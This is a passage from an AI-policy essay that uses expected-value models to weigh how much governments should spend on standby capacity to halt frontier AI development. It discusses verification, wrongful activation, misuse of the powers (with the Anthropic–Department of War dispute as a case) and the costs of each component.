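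Many experts put the risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the same plan would lower it to about 0.6%. A gain of nine points for a year's delay is much less than 67 but still far above Carlsmith's threshold. So a restriction can be worthwhile even if the estimated risk is low, but not if the research achieves nothing.

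The monthly limit on danger also protects people less than it seems to. If the danger stayed at the limit for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plans do much better only because they stay far below the limit most of the time. A law that set only a monthly limit could give the public a false sense of safety.

### Whether the restriction would hold

Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule and represents the rival only by a fixed limit on delay. The term e has to cover everything this leaves out, starting with whether anyone orders the restriction. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development* that a June 2026 US executive order set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and expressly ruled out its use as authority for mandatory licensing.

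Carlsmith expects a restriction to work fairly well at home once a government orders it. Governments already ban some biological and chemical weapons research, and aviation regulators judge whether an aircraft is safe without building aircraft themselves. But he is less hopeful about restrictions across borders, and other countries could undo a restriction even if every domestic company obeyed it.

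A country that is ahead could restrict AI alone for a while. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead, and that the closest rival would take about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. On that estimate, a restriction of up to a year would use up the country's lead but not yet leave it behind, and it wouldn't require inspecting anyone. The country could use its lead this way only once, however, and a halt longer than about a year would require rivals to stop too.

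Whether rivals would stop depends partly on what their leaders believe. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that rushes to build superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, but the chance falls to 10% if neither it nor its rival rushes. If the rival holds back, the country should too, provided it thinks a shared world order is at least 56% as good as one it leads, because a 90% chance of the shared order is then worth about as much as a 50% chance of its own. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too. Each country's restraint can therefore support the other's. But if its leaders think that rushing carries a 5% risk and waiting a 1% risk, they will wait only if they think a shared order is about 96% as good as their own, and few governments would accept that. Evidence that convinces only one government could therefore raise p but leave e close to zero.

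Koonin is much more doubtful that countries would cooperate. He argues that they comply with agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and defect otherwise, as with successive climate treaties, and that the temptation to defect will grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. In his view, democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could choose whether to comply, since nobody could check. He also expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose a lasting restriction because they would lose useful tools, whereas limits on nuclear weapons took no such tools from them. This objection seems stronger against a ten-year halt than a ten-month one.

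### What inspectors could find

Koonin's central objection is that restrictions on AI would be hard to verify. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants, reactors and special materials that inspectors can find, yet Iraq, Libya and North Korea evaded inspectors for periods. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to verify. A data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather, the chips are on sale, the methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He therefore thinks governments can oversee their own companies but can't constrain development worldwide.

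His example of undetectable training is a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on rented computers. That is far from the frontier, where the largest sites are too big to hide from satellites. If owners have to let inspectors inside, the inspectors also don't need to use satellites to tell a training run from a weather forecast. His objection is strong for small sites, for research that needs few chips, and for countries that refuse inspections, but much weaker for the largest training runs of 2026.

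But the number of chips needed keeps falling. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, a hidden project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a halted frontier in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a restriction because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that speeds up research could counteract this. Governments could hardly rule out secret research on better methods. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned such programmes.

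The strongest evidence on the other side is the supply chain for the chips. The most advanced ones depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The equipment is extremely expensive and specialised, so a hidden project couldn't easily make its own chips. A coalition that included the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could limit who receives new chips, though it couldn't recall those already sold. On the estimate above, a hidden project with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had would take a little over two years longer to catch up. Records of who bought which chips may therefore be among the most useful parts of standby capacity.

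Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that secret research on better methods may well defeat a restriction meant to last decades. The first few years are also when delay is most valuable in both Bostrom's and Gan's models.

But an international restriction may make less use of the time than a domestic one. To approve the next model, an inspector has to study how it works. A domestic regulator can do that without passing a company's secrets to its competitors. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and each government would expect its own methods to leak, perhaps directly into a hidden project. Countries that could agree to stop might therefore be unable to agree on when to restart, or might learn less while they wait. This would lower D as well as e.

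### When the restriction probably won't work

The 30% in the base example could be the product of a 60% chance that officials give the order in time, a 90% chance that domestic companies obey, and a 55% chance that nothing abroad undoes the restriction. If that last chance is only 10%, e falls to about 5%.

With e at 5% and everything else the same, the gain from building the capacity now is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $2 billion. Since the capacity costs $4.5 billion, building it brings a net loss of $2.5 billion, compared with a net gain of $7.5 billion in the original example. The capacity covers its cost only if e is above about 11%.

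Even this is too generous, because the formula leaves out the cost of restrictions that fail. Suppose a failed restriction costs $200 billion, the same as the halt at the start of this section. With a 10% chance that nothing abroad undoes it, an order succeeds 9% of the time. Even if an official were certain that AI needed restricting, the order would have an expected gain of $90 billion and an expected loss of $182 billion, so she shouldn't give it. On these figures, an order is worth giving only if its chance of success is above one in six. The government would have paid $4.5 billion for capacity that it should never use. If she gave the order anyway, the expected loss from having built the capacity would rise to about $6.7 billion.

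People who fear extinction can accept much worse odds. If D is 10,000, the capacity is worth a net 15.5 even when e is 5%, and the official should give the order despite the 91% chance of failure. For someone who expects serious but limited harm, whether the rest of the world will cooperate matters about as much as how dangerous AI is.

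## When having the option makes things worse

In the last example, standby capacity did harm beyond its price only because the official ordered a restriction that would probably fail. If she had left it unused, the government would have lost only $4.5 billion. When one person makes her own decisions, the ability to restrict AI can't do harm beyond its cost, because she doesn't have to use it. This is a theorem, but it doesn't carry over safely to governments.

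### Why a free option shouldn't hurt

Adding an item to a list of choices can't make the best item on the list worse. A person who gains an extra choice at no cost can always ignore it, so she never ends up with less than before. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the same for free information. Let u(a, θ) be her payoff from action a when the unknown fact is θ, and let x be a message she might receive. Then:

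E[ max_a E[u(a, θ) | x] ] ≥ max_a E[u(a, θ)]

The left side is her expected payoff if she hears the message before choosing, and the right side is her expected payoff if she chooses at once. If a* is her best immediate choice, she can still choose it after hearing any message, so her best choice then is at least as good as a*. That holds for every message, so it holds on average, and the average payoff of a* over all the messages is the right side.

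David Blackwell had already shown in the early 1950s that test A is at least as useful as test B to every decision-maker exactly when someone could imitate B by adding random errors to A's results. For example, no council, whatever its reservoir is worth, would do better with a dam test whose operator sometimes misreads the dial than with the same test read correctly.

These proofs describe one person who judges evidence correctly, keeps the same aims and trusts her later self, and whose options don't affect how others behave. Officials misjudge evidence and hand their powers to successors with different aims. Companies and foreign governments will know that the capacity exists and may behave differently because of it.

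### Restricting AI by mistake

The base example valued standby capacity at a net $7.5 billion and assumed that it never leads a government to restrict AI unnecessarily. Such mistakes have an expected cost of (1 − p)·r·C, where r is the added chance of wrongful activation and C is its cost. With p at 10% and C at $200 billion, each percentage point of r reduces the net value by $1.8 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

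| Added chance of wrongful activation (r) | Expected loss from mistakes | Net value of building now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3% | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 4.2% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 9 | −1.5 |
| 10% | 18 | −10.5 |

So one extra wrongful restriction in every 24 worlds where AI is harmless cancels the gain. The break-even point also depends heavily on C. If one wrongful restriction in ten became permanent and cost $2,000 billion, C would average $380 billion, and the capacity would lose money once r passed about 2.2%.

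An r of 10% is easy to reach. The dam tests gave a false warning for 10% of sound dams, and an official who halted AI after every warning from an equally good test would wrongly halt it in 10% of the cases where it was safe. A government without the capacity might receive the same false warnings, but it would need years to build the capacity before it could act, and by then better evidence would probably have shown that the warnings were false.

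A careful official can get the same protection by asking for a second opinion. If a second, independent test is as accurate as the first, only 1% of harmless cases fail both. The second test also misses a fifth of the real dangers, which cuts the gain from 12 to 9.6. Assuming the second test is quick, the net value is 9.6 − 4.5 − 1.8 = 3.3. The theorem therefore holds if the official is willing to wait for that test, but fails if she acts too soon because she expects people to blame her for any disaster she could have stopped and knows that nobody can prove a halt was unnecessary.

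Winter and Bullock discuss this objection as the danger of giving regulators a hammer. They accept it as legitimate, but answer that their proposals don't create the kind of power that lends itself to abuse. That is true because the proposals include no power to restrict AI. Testing models, collecting reports, hiring engineers and protecting whistleblowers restrict nobody, so r is close to zero. But a government with only those tools can't stop a training run either, so e stays close to zero until somebody passes another law.

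### What an unprepared government might do

Their better reply builds on their warning that unprepared officials would regulate too harshly. They argue that the better informed a government is, the less heavy-handed its emergency response has to be.

If they are right, the formula has to compare two kinds of mistake:

net value of building now = p·w·e·D − K − (1 − p)·(r₁C₁ − r₀C₀)

Let r₁ and C₁ be the chance and cost of a wrongful restriction by a prepared government, and r₀ and C₀ the same for an unprepared one. Suppose a prepared government wrongly restricts AI in 3% of harmless cases, at a cost of 200, while an unprepared one does so in only 2% but shuts down far too much, at a cost of 500. The net value is then 7.5 − 0.9 × (6 − 10) = 11.1. The prepared government makes mistakes more often, but their expected cost is lower because each one costs less.

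Winter and Bullock give no example of an unprepared government overreacting in this way, and one of their examples counts against them. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. The American agencies that regulated nuclear power had plenty of engineers and clear legal authority, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent overregulation.

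The events of 2026 favour them slightly. The EU's AI Office had enforcement powers throughout the autumn after the Hugging Face break-in but, as far as anyone has reported, used them only to ask questions. The United States had no such powers and settled for a voluntary accord. Neither overreacted, but the incident hurt few people, so it hardly tested either.

Better evidence would come from cases where an alarm turned out to be false. Researchers could look at how often aviation, drug and food regulators with emergency powers stopped something harmless, how long they took to reverse the order, and what governments without such regulators did after similar scares. They would have to count the alarms that led to nothing, which rarely make the news.

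Governments could also run exercises that give the same simulated warnings, most of them false, to officials with a trained staff and to officials without one, and record who orders a halt, how broad it is and how long it lasts. A few dozen exercises with each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as 5% against 30%. Distinguishing 3% from 5% would take about 1,500 with each group, and in the table above that small difference determines whether the capacity is worth having. Exercises would probably be more useful for estimating C, since a few might be enough to show whether untrained officials order much broader halts.

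### The Department of War and Anthropic

Even an official who never misreads the evidence will eventually hand her powers to someone with different aims. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, shows that a power can be used for something far from its original purpose.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use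 the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

The department argues that it needs suppliers it can rely on in wartime. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. He later said in court papers that the company's leaders had told him officials would have to call for permission to go beyond the two limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority didn't doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the company's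 conduct is what matters under the law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Its limits on these two uses were contract terms. The company couldn't see how the department used Claude or change a model already in place, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still emailing the company that they were "very close".

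The two rulings concern separate procurement laws, so both can stand for now. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

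This dispute was about buying software, and neither side was trying to slow AI down, but it matters here whichever court is right. Congress passed the 2010 law at issue in the California case out of concern about attacks on military computer systems, and the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. In 2026 officials used the law against an American company that had stated its terms openly. Lin's account is that they did so to punish a critic, but if the department is right that they acted properly, the power reaches much further than Congress seems to have intended. Either way, the government used its power over an AI company to press for fewer safety limits, the opposite of what most supporters of standby capacity want.

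Misuse adds another loss to the formula. If there is a 10% chance that the capacity is used for some other end, at a cost of $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion. Together with an r of 3%, this lowers the net value from 7.5 to −2.9. These figures are invented, and the capacity might add little to the chance of misuse, since the department needed no new AI law to act as it did in the dispute. But a power to stop training runs would threaten an AI company far more than losing its defence contracts would.

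Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, although such powers were for years a central interest of people who study AI governance. They think the government appears to be abusing its authority over Anthropic, but they point out that shutting a company out of supply chains, or forcing it to change a model, is what one might want the executive to do quickly in a real emergency. Their caution is reasonable, but without emergency powers an official has to ask the legislature first. If passing a law takes six months and there is never more than six months' notice, w is zero and the rest of the capacity can't stop anything in time.

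They suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This might stop an official from getting a machine to break the law, but it would have changed nothing in the Anthropic dispute, where people signed the orders and judges disagreed about the law. Their main safeguard, supervision of agencies by Congress and the White House, would not have helped either, because the president gave the first order himself and Hegseth notified the congressional committees only as he made the designation.

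Their reply on democratic legitimacy is more persuasive. Flexible powers often bypass the public, for example when an agency skips consultation so that it can change a rule quickly. They concede this conflict, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as the crash programme that Aschenbrenner predicts. Legislators can at least debate a standby law in public before a crisis. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the crash programme is, which they don't claim to know.

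### How companies and rivals might react

People with good insurance tend to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. An AI company might likewise train a riskier model if it expects the government to step in before anything terrible happens.

In the base example, AI needs restricting in 100 of 1,000 worlds. Without standby capacity, a restriction works in 9 of them and the other 91 each lose $1,000 billion. With it, a restriction works in 21 and 79 suffer the loss. Now suppose that having the capacity leads companies to take more risks, so that AI needs restricting in 110 worlds. A restriction then works in about 23 of them and 87 suffer the loss. That is only 4 fewer losses than without the capacity, which saves an average of about $4 billion across the 1,000 worlds, less than the $4.5 billion the capacity costs. The capacity is therefore a bad purchase if it raises p from 10%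 to 11%.

Companies might also hurry to finish before the capacity is ready. Suppose this adds half a point to p and moves ten percentage points of the dangerous cases from w into the group where notice is too short for anyone to act. The net value then falls from 7.5 to 0.4. A law that takes effect on a known date several years ahead gives companies the strongest reason to hurry, while hiring engineers gives them hardly any.

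The reaction could also go the other way. A company that might lose sixty days of training has a reason to avoid alarming inspectors, and it can do that by building safer models or by hiding bad results. Good's theorem assumes that information arrives regardless of what the listener can do with it, but companies supply much of the evidence about AI and may give less to an official who can shut them down. Nobody has measured any of these reactions. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow down together, which suggests that many developers would welcome a brake, but employees don't set their companies' schedules.

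Foreign governments will react too. Carlsmith suggests that the race to superintelligence may resemble a stag hunt, in which each hunter will hold his position if he trusts the others to do the same. A country's promise to hold back is easier to believe when others can see that it is able to stop its own companies. This would raise e if the rival also thinks the danger is real.

### Promises that a government won't keep

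In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can do badly by making the best decision at every moment. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people know that once enough houses are there, protecting them will be cheaper than letting them flood, so they build, and the government then pays for the defences. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

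A promise to halt AI after a serious warning has the same weakness. Suppose a halt would prevent an expected $300 billion of harm. It would cost $200 billion if businesses had kept a way to work without the newest models, and $400 billion if they hadn't. Keeping that fallback costs them $10 billion in total. If most businesses drop it, a halt will cost more than the harm it prevents, and the government will back down. Each business expects the others to drop their fallbacks, so it expects no halt and drops its own. When the warning comes, the government has the staff, the legal power and good evidence, but it is right not to order a halt because businesses no longer have the fallback.

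A law that ordered the halt automatically would solve this. Businesses would keep the fallback, and the halt would produce a net gain of 300 − 200 − 10 = $90 billion. But the law would also order a halt after every false warning, and the option was worth buying because it let the government respond to news. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids this conflict in their model because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it, but the model doesn't include customers who make themselves expensive to interrupt.

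Promises of restraint have the same weakness. Kydland and Prescott mention patents, which a government is tempted to cancel once the inventions exist. A government that promises to use its power over AI only for safety may likewise be tempted to demand other things once companies have sunk money into data centres. If investors expect that, the capacity will deter some of them even if no official ever uses it.

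### Limits written into the law

Legislators can change some of these figures, most simply by adding an expiry date. If a halt lapses after 60 days unless officials renew it on fresh evidence, a mistaken halt costs about $33 billion instead of $200 billion for a full year. With r at 5%, the net value is then 6 instead of −1.5, and the capacity breaks even at an r of about 25%. Officials can still renew the restrictions that AI needs, but the gain disappears if they renew every order out of habit.

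Narrow scope also lowers C, though it works slowly when officials ignore it. Hegseth's first announcement barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, while the 2010 law covers only certain national security systems. It took a lawsuit for government lawyers to accept that contractors could go on using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A law's wording can also be stretched. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the appeals judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A safety law would be harder to stretch if it tied the power to facts that outsiders can check, such as the size of a training run or failure in a test named in the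 law.

Outside approval lowers r. Suppose a judge blocks four in five mistaken orders and one in ten justified ones. Then r falls from 5% to 1%, the gain falls from 12 to 10.8, and the net value rises from −1.5 to 4.5. If she defers to the government and blocks only one in five mistaken orders, but still one in ten justified ones, the net value is −0.9. Judges could well defer. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it heard Anthropic's case, citing the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

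Approval also takes time, which matters most when notice is short. In the opening example, the minister's order takes effect at once and a judge reviews it within a week, so the review doesn't delay the order. A mistake that the judge catches costs about $4 billion.

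## How much to spend, and on which parts

Safeguards such as a judge's review limit the harm from mistakes, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much standby capacity to buy. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open, because they think even a 5% chance of helping would repay the cost a thousand times over. They tell governments to avoid measures that would backfire or hold back innovation, but otherwise not to worry about the money.

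This is close to right for the first items on their list. The lapsed Biden-era reporting rule would have required each company to send one email every few months. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2023), in its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment*, put the net cost of a regime for AI in general at £351.1 million, roughly a tenth of the invented $4.5 billion in the base example. But "almost unlimited" would also cover a worldwide inspectorate, and the argument for that is much weaker.

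### Why large stakes don't justify any budget

In the base example, ready capacity prevents the loss in 12% of the worlds where AI needs restricting (a 40% chance of suitable notice multiplied by a 30% chance of success). Each percentage point is worth $1 billion. Suppose the first $1.5 billion buys six points, the next $1.5 billion buys four and the next buys two. The government has then spent $4.5 billion for a benefit of $12 billion. If another $1.5 billion would add only one point, the government should stop there, because the extra spending would lose $0.5 billion even though the total benefit is more than twice the total cost. Capacity that worked in every dangerous world would be worth no more than $100 billion, though this limit rises with the size of the disaster.

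The money could also be spent on other things, including AI safety research. Without standby capacity, 91 worlds in 1,000 in the base example each lose $1,000 billion, so every percentage point off the chance that AI needs restricting saves about $9.1 billion on average. If $4.5 billion of safety research lowered that chance by more than 1.3 points, it would do more good than the capacity, but nobody knows whether it would. Safety research and standby capacity also compete for the same few engineers, and a bigger budget doesn't quickly produce more of them.

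A more serious problem is that huge stakes multiplied by tiny, unsupported probabilities can justify opposite policies. Suppose an advocate claims that an international inspectorate would lower the chance of a $500 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, an expected benefit of $5 billion. An opponent claims that it would raise the chance of an equally costly world police state by the same amount, which cancels the benefit. Neither has any evidence for the figure, so a slightly larger guess by either one would decide the policy.

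Winter and Bullock notice this problem in other writers' argument that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a very small risk of it outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that the risks of AI aren't necessarily "more infinite" than the benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The same reply applies to their own 5%, which leaves out the chance of doing harm. They do exclude measures that seem likely to do net harm, but then the case for spending depends on that judgement about each measure, however high the stakes.

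Some of the downsides aren't financial, such as wrongful restrictions, misuse and lost political capital. Winter and Bullock would use political capital without limit too, although they point out how few laws Congress passes. If Congress passes only one AI law in the next few years, a fight over an inspectorate might leave the country without incident reports.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman formalized the argument from huge stakes in a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change. His "dismal theorem" covers cases where the chance of a disaster shrinks more slowly than its harm grows. Suppose a gamble has a one-half chance of losing $1 billion, a one-quarter chance of losing $3 billion, a one-eighth chance of losing $9 billion, and so on without end. Each step adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite, and any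 price seems worth paying to avoid the gamble. In Weitzman's version, the chances shrink slowly because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes, and the harm grows quickly because people who dislike risk regard losing nearly everything as unboundedly bad. The economics blog EconoSpeak (2018) describes the lesson he drew as an insurance principle, by which policy should aim to avoid the worst cases.

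William Nordhaus replied in the same year that the theorem makes an important point but holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that his mathematical form was somewhat arbitrary but that other forms gave much the same result.

Weitzman's warning is useful because an analyst who looks only at likely outcomes can miss most of the expected loss. But analysts can't use the theorem to set a budget. In the example, the expected loss is finite only if someone caps the worst loss, and nobody can check which cap is right. A cap of $1,000 trillion gives an expected loss of about $316 billion, and a cap ten times higher gives about $742 billion. The insurance principle also doesn't settle which policy counts as insurance when the worst cases include both a runaway AI and a permanent tyranny.

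### Asking how likely the bad case must be

Break-even analysis doesn't require an estimate of how likely the bad case is. The analyst calculates how likely it would have to be for the purchase to be worth its cost, then asks whether that figure is defensible. Gibson and Tang (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, include break-even analysis among the approaches that suit AI rules, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly when costs are very uncertain and possible harms are close to existential. They also suggest treating such rules as real options, and think policymakers should err on the side of caution.

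With the letters of the earlier formula, and leaving out wrongful activation, the break-even probability is:

p* = K / (w · e · D)

For the base example this gives the same 3.75% as before. An official doesn't have to know whether the true probability is 5% or 30%, since the capacity is worth buying in either case. She should buy it if she can reject the view that the probability is below 3.75%, and not otherwise.

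The method still relies on guesswork, because w, e and D are also guesses. If a restriction has only a 5% chance of success, the break-even probability rises from 3.75% to 22.5%, which is much harder to defend. An honest analyst would therefore publish both figures and explain what would lead her to believe each.

Opponents can also use this method. The base example has a net value of $7.5 billion. If officials might use the capacity for another purpose, at a cost of $50 billion, the chance of that would have to be above 15% to make the purchase a bad one. Someone who opposes the capacity on those grounds should be able to explain why the chance is that high.

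### What a court said about the value of waiting

Governments already make some decisions in which option value matters, and a court has ruled on it in one of them. The US Department of the Interior leases areas of seabed to oil companies under five-year programmes. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* (2013), Livermore argued that the department treated each area as a now-or-never choice. It compared the value of the oil with the cost of extraction and the risk of spills, but left out the value of waiting to learn more about all three. As a result, he argued, the country drilled too early. Private companies had long used option models for decisions of this kind.

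He then took the argument to court for the Center for Sustainable Economy, an Oregon nonprofit that challenged the programme for 2012 to 2017. In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit accepted the economics and wrote that there is a "tangible present economic benefit to delaying the decision to drill", because drilling gets safer and cheaper, scientists learn more about pollution, and renewable energy reduces the need for oil. The judges also counted the drawback of delay, which is that fuel people could use today stays in the ground.

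But the judges didn't require the department to put a number on that benefit. It had considered the value of waiting in words, and had put off lease sales in two Arctic seas until late in the programme to gather more information. The judges thought this was enough, because the nonprofit hadn't pointed to an established way of calculating the value for offshore leases, and the department would have had to guess how fast several technologies would improve. They called their ruling narrow, and said that an agency can't replace a well-established calculation with words whenever that suits it. One judge dissented, but only over whether the nonprofit had the right to sue. In The Conversation's *Offshore drilling*, Livermore says that the ruling rejected the now-or-never fallacy even though it left the leasing plan in place.

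The ruling applies to a law that requires the department to consider timing, and no such law covers AI, but it is still a fair guide to what an agency could defend. An official who explains in words what she expects to learn by waiting, and changes her schedule accordingly, has a stronger legal position than one who invents a precise dollar figure. In 2025 the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a later leasing programme in *Healthy Gulf* and repeated that the law requires reasoned decisions but not perfect analysis.

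The comparison fails in one respect, because oil stays in the ground while the department waits, but standby capacity may be useless if it is built late.

### The demanding end

Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, the machinery for halting frontier AI worldwide on demand, is the most expensive kind of standby capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) roughly lists the parts it would need, drawing mostly on earlier work at MIRI. The paper's "Compute Pause Button" would stop any training run above a set amount of computation. It combines limits built into chips, records of where chips go and who uses them, and laws on production and export.

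The parts that could be ready soonest are the easiest to defeat. A licensing system would let each chip do a fixed amount of computation and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips within about a year by updating their built-in software, but a determined owner could tamper with the software or forge a licence. Caps on how many chips can work together might also take less than a year, but DeepMind researchers have since undermined the idea by training models with about a hundredth of the connection capacity between chips that training used to need. The strongest design seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. This needs several more years of research, and users could still try to split a large training run into small ones.

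Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their three kinds of measure to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. If they are right, buying the parts one at a time is a mistake, since even a perfect register of chips is little use without a law that lets someone act on it. This objection is strong for a worldwide halt but weaker for a government that wants to be able to stop its own companies, because their largest training runs happen at a few sites that inspectors can visit, with no need for special chips.

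*Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt now, lists ten ways to check compliance, from satellite images and customs records to inspections of data centres. It says ASML's chip-printing machines already have remote kill switches, so in some ways the pause button exists. Those switches could stop the supply of new chips but would not affect chips already running. The group's most practical suggestion, which is also its cheapest, is to list every company and data centre that has AI chips and call them.

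### The parts one by one

The table sets out seven parts that a government could buy. The entries on use and misuse are partly judgements.

| Part | Cost | Build time | Use if never activated | Scope for misuse | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | An email every few months from about five companies, in a similar US rule that lapsed | About 18 months for a law | Companies and officials learn from each other's accidents | Low, though reports could leak trade secrets | Winter and Bullock |
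| Expert staff | Britain began with £100 million | Two to three years | Better decisions on ordinary AI rules and purchases | Low without new powers | Winter and Bullock; Transformer |
| Testing bodies | The US body gets about a tenth of the British one's funding | Both countries have one already | Finds faults before release | Low to moderate, since officials could favour some firms | Winter and Bullock |
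| Research on verification | Small beside the hardware it might lead to | Under a year to several years, depending on the method | More secure chips | Low at the research stage | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Chip location records | Low for a list, high for tracking millions of new chips a year | Months for a list, four or five years for remote checks on most chips | Helps to catch smugglers and enforce export rules | Moderate, since the records show spies where to look | PauseAI; Al Ramiah and colleagues |
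| Powers to halt training | Little to enact, a great deal if used wrongly | 18 months or more in normal times | May deter reckless training runs | High | Judge Lin's ruling in the Anthropic case |
| International inspectorate | Probably the largest item | Years, and only after a treaty | Some trust between rival countries | Moderate to high, since inspectors could pass on secrets | Al Ramiah and colleagues; PauseAI; Koonin |

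Standby staff may cost less than a full agency. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of experts from private companies whom the government could call on in an emergency, though many of them would have a stake in the company under investigation. They also want governments to help companies protect their models from theft. Any standby budget should include this protection, because a halt at home is worth much less if a rival has already stolen the model.

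The next table applies the formula to each part, assuming the government buys them in the order shown. Costs and gains are in billions of dollars. The figures are invented but add up to those in the base example. The third column shows how many percentage points each part contributes to the 12% chance that ready capacity prevents the loss.

| Part | Cost | Points added | Gain if p is 10% | Break-even p |
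|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Expert staff | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Testing bodies | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Research on verification | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Chip location records | 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 | 3% |
| Powers to halt training | 0.1 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| International inspectorate | 2.6 | 2 | 2.0 | 13% |
| All seven | 4.5 | 12 | 12.0 | 3.75% |

The whole package has a net value of 7.5, but the inspectorate loses 0.6. A government that judged only the total would buy the inspectorate anyway. For someone who fears a disaster ten times as large, the inspectorate's break-even probability falls from 13% to 1.3%, which makes it easily worth buying. The real disagreement between people who want only engineers and reports and people who want an Off Switch is therefore about how large the disaster would be, and they can have it even if they agree on how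 likely trouble is.

The power to halt training looks like the best value in the table, partly because the table adds it after the staff who would judge the evidence. Without them, it might add one point instead of six. It makes more sense to assess the staff, the testers and the power together. They add 8.5 points for $1.35 billion and break even at about 1.6%.

The power also brings nearly all the risk of wrongful activation, which the table leaves out. If having the power leads to a mistaken $200 billion halt in 3% of harmless cases, its break-even probability rises from 0.2% to about 9%. A judge who blocks four in five mistaken orders and one in ten justified ones lowers it to about 2.4%. So the power needs the most careful drafting, even though it is the cheapest item on the list, and paying for a court's time is probably the best value of all.

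### Buying in stages

Research on verification is worth funding because the government can use it to find out whether the expensive parts would work, though the research doesn't by itself raise the chance of success.

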